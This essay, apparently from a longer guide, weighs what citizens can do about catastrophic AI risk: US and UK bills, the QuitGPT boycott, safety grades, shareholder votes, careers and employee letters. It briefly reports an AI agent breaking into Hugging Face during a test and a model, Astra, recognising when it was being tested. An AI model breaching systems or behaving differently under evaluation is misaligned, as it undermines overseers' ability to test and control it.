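ControlAI has mostly lobbied legislators directly. Leticia García Martínez, who works there, wrote that she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and found that few were up to date on AI risk. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British and devolved parliaments had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. We can fairly credit the campaign with their support, since ControlAI asked for it, but that support has not produced a law. Professional staff did much of the work in private meetings, so we can learn little from it about what a constituent's email adds.

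In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim. We don't know whether the statement led to the bill, because much else happened in between.

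In July, for instance, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. They may already have been preparing a bill, since two days is very little time to write one, but the incident seems to explain the timing better than any petition does.

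PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 drew a few hundred people, who walked past AI companies' offices in King's Cross. It was among the largest protests about AI up to then, but the Tea Party rallies were roughly a thousand times as large. No British law followed the march, though it may still have recruited people who will organise later ones, and any effect of that on policy would take years to appear.

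A newer group, Irreplaceable, has launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development and budgeted at least $1 million for it, AP reports. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which drew roughly a million people to a rally in New York in 1982. The United States never adopted a freeze. Ronald Reagan later signed an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union, but historians still argue about how much the movement influenced it.

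### What could a citizen support or oppose in December 2026?

Congress has many AI proposals before it but has not passed a frontier-AI law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The table covers the main federal options, with details from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Broadband Breakfast, and two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

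| Proposal | What it would do | Who would enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Require audits, incident reports and safety assessments, without binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department, which could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Commerce Department |
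| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Commerce Department, relying on independent testers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down | Department of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | The new agency |
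| Anthropic's private draft | Require testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation | Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model |

A citizen who writes to a legislator can avoid confusion by naming the bill's sponsors as well as its title, because Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different "SAFE AI Act". His bill would have a federal standards agency lead the testing.

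This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. A December letter about any of the other bills is mainly a request about what the next Congress should take up.

In the new Congress, a constituent of a wavering Republican has more chance of changing the result of a vote on AI regulation than a constituent of a committed Democrat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Even if every Democrat backs a bill, it needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back and prefers the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House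 Republicans.

The states have gone further. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists four of their laws. Scott Wiener's law in California has been in force since January 2026, and Alex Bores's RAISE Act takes effect in New York in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Citizens can still influence a law after it passes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

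Britain still has no law for frontier developers. People there can press for or against the bill that Labour promised, but they have no text to examine. The European Union has had binding rules since August 2025, when its AI Act began to require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A European who wants the rules changed can write to a member of the European Parliament or sign a citizens' initiative. If an initiative collects a million valid signatures, the Commission must reply, but it does not have to propose a law.

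### Which facts about a bill could change someone's mind?

Before supporting a bill, a citizen can check whom it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which came days before the bill, began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. Someone inclined to support the bill might first ask Lieu to amend it.

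What a bill requires and when it takes effect can also matter. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills because it could in effect ban companies from fully automating AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would not apply for 18 months. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the next year would get little from the bill beyond those orders.

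People who agree about the risk disagree about who should enforce the rules. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would need a judge's order to block a model. It could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A reader who fears that officials would abuse the power to block models may welcome these limits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the limits could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

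A federal bill's effect on state laws is easy to overlook. It can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding obligations on audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws, and Jay Obernolte, the bill's original Republican sponsor, has not signed on. Two people who ask their representatives to support "the FRONTIER Act" could therefore want opposite effects on state laws. The SAFE AI Act would set a floor, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

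The AI Kill Switch Act would impose fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. The cost of such laws to everyone else is much harder to estimate than the fines, and it is central to the case against them.

### What are the reasons to oppose these rules?

A law that delays advanced AI could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose a law delays by three months medical advances that would save a million lives a year. As a result, 250,000 people would die. If the law also lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points, it saves eight million lives in expectation, so it is still well worth having. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost when the reduction is about 0.003 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% should therefore support this law only if it would remove nearly a third of that risk.

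This objection is stronger against a licensing scheme such as the MONITOR Act than against audits and incident reports, which need not delay anything, and it is strongest against a ban.

Another reason is Joe Lonsdale's point that China won't wait. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar objection to a pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still favours slowing down, and has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replies that only a ban would be enough.

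Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about half to three-quarters of that lead. The loss might be smaller, because companies could keep working in other ways during the wait, or larger if every new model brought another delay. Export controls on chips might also slow the rivals. A reader who thinks a narrow lead makes everyone safer has good reason to oppose a wait, but can still support incident reporting.

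The last objection is that big companies want regulation because it keeps out smaller ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety. But he also thinks companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to favour regulation, because they are vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

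Supporters can point to thresholds that spare smaller companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a start-up that earns less than $500 million from its model, and the FRONTIER Act would require more of large developers than of small ones. But a revenue threshold could also exclude a capable model that people download for free, since it may earn its developer very little. Companies can also benefit from weak rules. If Anthropic's draft became law, it would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, and Hashim thinks it could forestall stronger regulation later. So a citizen who distrusts the big developers might oppose a bill because it burdens their competitors or because it requires too little of the big developers.

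## Do choices of AI products and investments affect the risk?

A citizen who distrusts a big developer can also stop giving it money, and she can do so without waiting for Congress. Cancelling a $20 monthly chatbot subscription takes a couple of minutes and saves her $240 a year. But it lowers the risk of AI catastrophe only if the developer or its rivals act differently as a result.

| Choice | How it might affect the risk | Where the path is weak |
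| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI or avoiding it | Fewer users make the industry less attractive to investors | New users elsewhere hide one person's absence |
| Paying or using a free version | Subscriptions help to fund more capable models | Investors fund them too |
| Picking one company over another | Careful companies grow and careless ones shrink | The careful company may spend the money on racing |
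| Refusing to let a company train on one's chats | Less data makes for less capable models | One person's chats are a tiny part of the data |
| Keeping an AI agent out of one's accounts | A system acting against human intentions can do less | One household's accounts would give it little power |
| Selling shares, or voting them | Capital costs more, or managers change course | Someone else buys the shares, and founders often control the votes |

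Refusing to share data and restricting agents (AI systems that act for the user, for instance by paying bills) are sensible whatever their effect on the wider risk, because they protect the user's privacy and savings.

Most people who limit their AI use seem to do so for personal reasons like these. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, done with Responsible AI UK, in which 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use. The two most common reasons had little to do with catastrophe: privacy, security and compliance (29%), and a preference for working as they already do (22%). In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

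### How much does one subscription matter to a developer?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One $20-a-month subscription is about five billionths of that revenue, and a million cancellations would reduce it by 0.48%.

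The $50 billion comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly gave nearly the same figure for the end of September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, had put it near $70 billion that month, which now looks too high or reflects a different measure. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), in The Straits Times, cites an anonymous source for third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which is $40 billion at an annual rate. Across that range, a million cancellations come to between 0.3% and 0.6% of revenue, so the uncertainty makes little difference to someone deciding whether to cancel.

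OpenAI also spends far more than its customers pay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. A million cancellations would cost the company $240 million a year, about as much as it lost every two days that quarter. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet to draw on.

Investors do watch revenue, though, so a large enough shortfall could matter. OpenAI's November revenue figure was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, a gap of about $12 billion, or 50 million subscriptions at $20 a month. The Wall Street Journal describes growing pressure to improve the company's finances, but no plan to slow down. OpenAI was preparing new models for markets such as cybersecurity and expanding its advertising. A developer short of money may do less research, but it may also rush to release its products.

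A user who won't give up ChatGPT can still stop paying for it. About 100 million customers pay, which is 8.5% of weekly users. Gupta reports in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that advertising reached an annual rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, though Friar said she did not want to oversell the one-day figure. Even at that rate, advertising would bring in less than $3 a year for each of the billion or so people who don't pay. A subscriber who moves to the free version therefore deprives OpenAI of nearly all of her $240 a year, while the company still bears the cost of answering her questions.

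### Can a single purchase make a difference?

Philosophers debating whether a single purchase makes a difference have mostly used the example of buying chicken. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considers a shopper who thinks that buying one chicken cannot affect how many chickens farmers raise. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who has no idea how many have sold since the last order has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens' worth of harm, so the expected harm is one chicken's worth, whatever the size of the crate.

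The reasoning we used for the letters to the senator would also apply to a developer that adds a block of computing for every 100,000 subscriptions.

Mark Budolfson replies, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), that Kagan confuses the average effect of a purchase with the expected effect of one more. In real supply chains, shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers even out orders, and the farmer sees only a noisy total. A shopper who knows this may have good reason to think her purchase has much less than a 1 in 25 chance of triggering anything.

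Slack alone doesn't prove Budolfson right. If a large fall in sales would reduce production, some individual purchases must make a difference, and a shopper who can't tell which ones should expect hers to have about the average effect. Budolfson's argument is strongest when she has evidence that sales are far from any level at which anyone would respond. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimate that when people eat one pound less chicken, production falls by only about 0.76 pounds, because the lower price leads others to eat more. Kagan can cite that figure as evidence that the market responds to demand, but Budolfson can reply that it is also an average.

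I think Budolfson's argument is the stronger one for AI subscriptions. Farmers have to raise another bird for each extra chicken sold, but a developer trains a model once and then sells it to everybody. When a customer leaves, the developer immediately saves the computing that would have answered her questions. Spending on training more capable systems is more dangerous, and developers commit to it years ahead. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, so a subscriber has some evidence that her $240 is nowhere near a threshold. She can't be certain, because the company still has to raise money from investors who care about growth.

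Suppose that losing a year's revenue would make OpenAI cut back enough to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, and that every dollar lost contributed equally. Cancelling one $240 subscription would then save about 0.4 lives in expectation, nearly three times our estimate for a presidential vote. If Budolfson is right that the true effect is a hundredth of the average, cancelling would save 0.004 lives. It would save none if the subscriber spent the $240 on a rival whose growth is just as dangerous.

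### What happened when people quit ChatGPT?

The largest test so far is QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT that began in early February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that it started after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. The campaign grew quickly in late February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military networks after Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

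Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have been the main motive. The closest link to it is a complaint in Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* that Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes state AI laws.

The boycott organisers' count rose from 17,000 sign-ups in the early weeks to 1.5 million people by 2 March, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026), and later to four million. The count includes more than cancellations. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that an earlier total included people who had pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott. The organisers told Tom's Guide, in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, that the four million figure is based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and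 credible app usage data", so someone who signed and then posted about it twice could be counted three times.

The campaign also claimed 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. If that is right and they were all $20-a-month plans, OpenAI lost $360 million a year, or 0.7% of its current revenue.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports independent data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that show a real but smaller reaction. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day on Saturday 28 February. Daily American users fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose to the top of Apple's US app chart.

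The boycott's effect in the months that followed is harder to determine. ChatGPT's share of daily users was already falling before the boycott, and its drop to 38.7% in March was the fourth in a row, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia also found that Claude's share in the United States rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) attributes much of the company's rise to its early focus on coding, which was unrelated to the Pentagon. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), which measures the traffic that chatbots send to other websites, found that Claude's March spike eased in April.

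A company can lose market share and still gain users if the market is growing. The boycott probably sent some customers to Anthropic, but ChatGPT kept growing. It had about 900 million weekly users at the time of the boycott, and the figures OpenAI gave investors in November imply about 1.2 billion.

### When do boycotts change what companies do?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* uses a 25% threshold from a study of social norms to calculate that the boycott would need 225 million people. The blog concedes that the study concerned small groups rather than markets. A bigger problem is that boycotts don't usually succeed by taking away a large share of sales.

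Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American corporations announced between 1990 and 2005, and found that companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their reputation or sales had already been declining. OpenAI got plenty of bad publicity in March, but its revenue was growing fast. A campaign that started now, after two flat months and before a stock-market listing planned for 2027, would be better timed.

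It is hard even to establish that a boycott reduced sales. In 2003, Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the Iraq war. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie (2009) estimated that the boycott reduced sales by 26% at its peak and 13% over six months. Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz (2007) found no effect once they allowed for the season and a decline already under way. France did not change its policy.

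Boycotts can also lead their opponents to buy more. In 2020, people on social media called for a boycott of the food company Goya after its chief executive praised Trump. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu (2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, and that the increase disappeared within three weeks.

*Out of Site* (2018), a paper on software to assist boycotts, notes that organisers and participants often can't tell how effective a boycott has been, because nobody records the purchases that people did not make. Someone who cancels an AI subscription has no equivalent of the second radon test that shows a homeowner whether the repair worked.

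A campaign's chance of success probably also depends on what it asks for. A company can publish a safety report, or stop an executive's political donations from embarrassing it, without giving up its business, but it can't stop building more capable AI and carry on as before. Brockman withdrew a planned donation to Leading the Future this year, but he did so because OpenAI's employees objected, and employees are much harder to replace than customers.

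### Can a buyer tell which company is safer?

The most comprehensive rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition grades nine companies. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, where an A is 4.0. The last column below shows the grades for "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI and its research on the problem.

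| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades would be little help to someone who cares mainly about catastrophe and is choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies have the same grade for existential safety, and Anthropic's overall lead comes largely from governance, openness and its handling of present harms. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the Institute's 2025 statement on banning superintelligence. A reader who thinks such a ban would do harm has reason to discount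 the endorsement indicator.

The grades also measure how careful a company is, not how dangerous it is. DeepSeek has an F, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose which companies to grade. A careless company with a mediocre model may add less to the risk than a fairly careful one with the best model.

The Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, and the leading companies are disclosing less. The summer grades use evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach. SaferAI's rating is narrower, covering only companies' published safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch covered more but was last updated in September 2025.

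No study seems to have tested whether companies with better grades cause fewer serious incidents. Such a test would be hard with only nine companies and four editions of the Index. Researchers disagree about the effect of grades even for restaurants, where there are thousands of cases. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that fewer people in Los Angeles County were hospitalized with food poisoning after restaurants had to display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and attributed the drop to the end of an earlier salmonella outbreak.

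The Index could still do some good even if nobody uses it to decide what to buy. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and King's findings suggest that a grade is more likely to affect them that way than through purchases.

### Does paying a careful company slow the race or speed it up?

Suppose that a buyer moves $240 from company A to company B, and that each dollar of revenue adds k to the risk. The change in risk is

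240 × (k_B − k_A),

where k_A and k_B are the values of k for the two companies. Switching helps only if k_B is the smaller. A buyer who leaves A and goes without needs to know only that k_A is above zero.

People who favour switching think that k is low or even negative for a careful company, because its revenue pays for safety research and its success may show competitors that caution attracts customers. In March, customers flocked to Anthropic just after it turned down the Pentagon's terms, which gives this view some support. They can also argue that some company will be at the frontier anyway, so it might as well be the one that takes the danger most seriously.

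Critics think that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has spent much of 2026 catching up with Anthropic and has responded with new models and aggressive price cuts. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Anthropic also warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models advance faster than its ability to make them safe.

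Customers who choose an AI company for its caution also have weaker commitments to rely on. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some of them cite what competitors might do. Critics of the race would predict this. Anthropic is also too large to need its customers' encouragement, with third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion, although the two have calculated revenue differently.

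I don't think anyone can confidently say whether k_B − k_A is positive or negative for the leading companies. A buyer with no firm view on it can reasonably choose a chatbot for its quality, price and privacy. If she thinks the race itself is the danger, going without a chatbot makes more sense than switching to another company's.

Business customers have more influence than households. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and more than half of the Fortune 500 each paid it at least $100,000 over twelve months. A business that spends $100,000 a year brings in as much as about 417 subscribers paying $20 a month. An individual subscriber would never get an outside safety audit, but someone who helps choose her employer's software could ask a supplier for one before signing.

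### What can a small shareholder do?

Selling shares affects a company less directly than cancelling a subscription, because another investor pays the seller and the company neither gains nor loses money. A company receives investors' money when it issues new shares, as Anthropic did in November, when it raised $81 billion. After that, selling the shares can hurt the company only by lowering the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money later.

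Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that ethical investors have only a tiny effect on a company's cost of capital when they sell its shares, because other investors readily buy them. They calculate that people who refuse to hold the shares would need to own more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise that cost by even one percentage point.

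In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare leaving a harmful company, through divestment or a consumer boycott, with voting to change it. When some people leave, others who care less about the harm take their place, which undoes part of the effect. In a vote, the majority can make the company change, so shareholders who each care only a little about the harm can still bring about the better result.

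Investors' influence over an AI company depends on their votes, which often aren't proportional to their shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. This arrangement is meant to keep profit-seeking investors from overriding safety, but it would also keep safety-minded investors from overruling the company. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also control most of the votes at their companies. OpenAI has no public shares yet. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gives each share one vote.

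Under American rules adopted in 2020, someone who had owned $2,000 of a company's shares for three years could submit a proposal for all shareholders to vote on. The results are usually advisory and most proposals fail, but managers notice when a large minority votes in favor. In 2024, a union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote, though the proposal was about ethics and workers' rights rather than catastrophe.

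A small investor can occasionally win a shareholder vote by persuading large investors. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, got three directors elected because big fund managers backed its case on climate. The campaign cost millions of dollars, so few citizens could copy it. Most people who own shares hold them through a pension or an index fund, whose manager votes on their behalf. Some managers now let savers pick from a few voting policies, which takes minutes.

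One reason for a person to own AI shares is that they could make up for some of the wages she would lose if AI took her job, since the companies that build AI may then be worth far more. If she sold $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1.4 trillion, the value Anthropic sought when it listed, she would be selling about seven billionths of the company. The sale would have almost no effect on the company, but she could lose a large part of her protection against lost wages.

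## Who can help through a career, a donation or speaking up at work?

A small shareholder has almost no influence over a frontier developer, but some people can help through their work. Someone who works on reducing the risk for a few thousand of the about 80,000 hours in a working life could do far more than she could with votes and letters. Few people can do this, and even the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours concedes that most people can't switch to working on the issue full time.

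### How many people face this career decision?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and campaigning. The author listed the organisations and guessed the size of each from its website, LinkedIn and publications. Several readers thought the estimate was too low. One noticed that revisions had repeatedly raised the figures for earlier years, and reasoned that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. Even 3,000 people would be fewer than one in a million of the world's workers.

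Many more people would like to join them. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, a rate of about 6%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* In policy and strategy the rate was about 4%, though applicants could choose several subjects. In 2022 MATS accepted about a third of those who applied. Other programmes are at least as selective. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by the organisers of one, describes acceptance rates below 5% as very common.

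These figures allow a rough guess at how many people have a real decision to make. Suppose the field hires 2,000 people next year, and each post attracts 20 serious applicants who apply for nothing else. Those 40,000 applicants would be about one adult in 8,000 if they all lived in the United States and Britain. The true share is probably smaller, since people apply from all over the world and usually for several posts. A message could reach people who have never heard of such jobs, but it wouldn't increase the number of jobs.

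Organisations in the field also employ people who aren't programmers, including lawyers, lobbyists, writers, event organisers and accountants. An accountant can usually do her job without knowing much about AI, but someone who runs a fellowship or decides which projects get grants needs to know the field well. Policy jobs tend to be in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. MIRI also lists as options computer security and, as a long shot, research into enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve the technical problem.

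Employers seem to have the most trouble finding experienced people, such as heads of operations and researchers who can supervise others. Training programmes mostly produce junior people. They may have produced 2,000 to 2,500 in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier by the LessWrong estimate. Someone who has run a hospital's operations may therefore be able to contribute more than a bright graduate, if she can persuade an employer that she understands the risk.

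### What difference would one more person make?

A person can do useful work in a job and still make little difference by taking it, if someone else would have done it almost as well. Suppose an applicant would do 100 units of useful work a year and the runner-up would do 90. She adds 10 units a year by taking the job. She also frees the runner-up to do something else that may be useful, and gives up whatever good she did in her old job. If the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, she adds the full 100.

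Mentors at MATS ranked 189 applicants, and the 63 who did not get an offer went on a waiting list. So a person who turns down a place probably passes it to someone a mentor also wanted. That person would make more difference in a post that has been empty for a year, even if it sounds less exciting.

Personal fit, or how well someone's abilities suit a job, can change which job lets them do the most good. A gifted organiser who writes poor code might do 40 units of work as a researcher and 150 running the office. If she takes the research job, she could leave the world slightly worse off, because the runner-up would have done it better.

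Applying can be worthwhile even when the odds are poor. Suppose an application takes five hours, the applicant values her time at £20 an hour, and she has a 3.5% chance of success. Applying is worthwhile if a place is worth more than about £2,860 to her. The fellowship's organisers let each applicant decide what her time is worth, since some people enjoy applying and others dread it. The 3.5% is an average, and her own chance may be quite different.

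She also has to consider whether the work could do harm, as MIRI warns that alignment research can. She would weigh the possible harm against the possible benefit, as she would for a bill that might backfire.

### Should someone who fears the risk work for a frontier developer?

People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree most about whether to work at the companies creating the risk. Those in favour say that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that managers listen to colleagues more than to protesters. OpenAI's staff objected to Greg Brockman's political donation, which supports the second point. Even MIRI, which wants frontier development to stop, strongly supports the research Chris Olah leads at Anthropic into what happens inside AI models.

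Those against joining an AI company say that every good hire speeds up the race, and that competition limits what anyone inside can achieve. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives an example that both sides could use. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests on a model called Astra. The testers then reported that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it could recognise about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a 2025 revision of its safety rules, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, so employees who persuade their managers to adopt a safeguard could still see it dropped because of another company's decision.

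People who take these jobs sometimes say that someone else would build the models anyway. That weakens the case against joining, but it weakens the case for joining just as much, since someone else would probably do the safety research too. The case for joining is strongest when a piece of safety work would go undone without that particular person. It is weakest for an engineer who makes training faster and expects to influence the company through informal conversations with colleagues. Someone who thinks the greater danger is China developing advanced AI first would consider the engineer's job the more useful one.

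### What happened when employees spoke up?

People who already work for a developer can also decide whether to say publicly what worries them. OpenAI has roughly 10,500 staff and 1.2 billion weekly users, so one employee is a much larger share of its staff than one user is of its users.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public and for companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. The Hill reported that six of the signatories stayed anonymous.

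The largest such effort so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter released in July. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by the next day. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to don't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

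Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

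The company helped to word the letter, so it is weak evidence that employees can push a company where it doesn't want to go. But a copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They apparently saw some risk in signing even a letter the company had helped to word.

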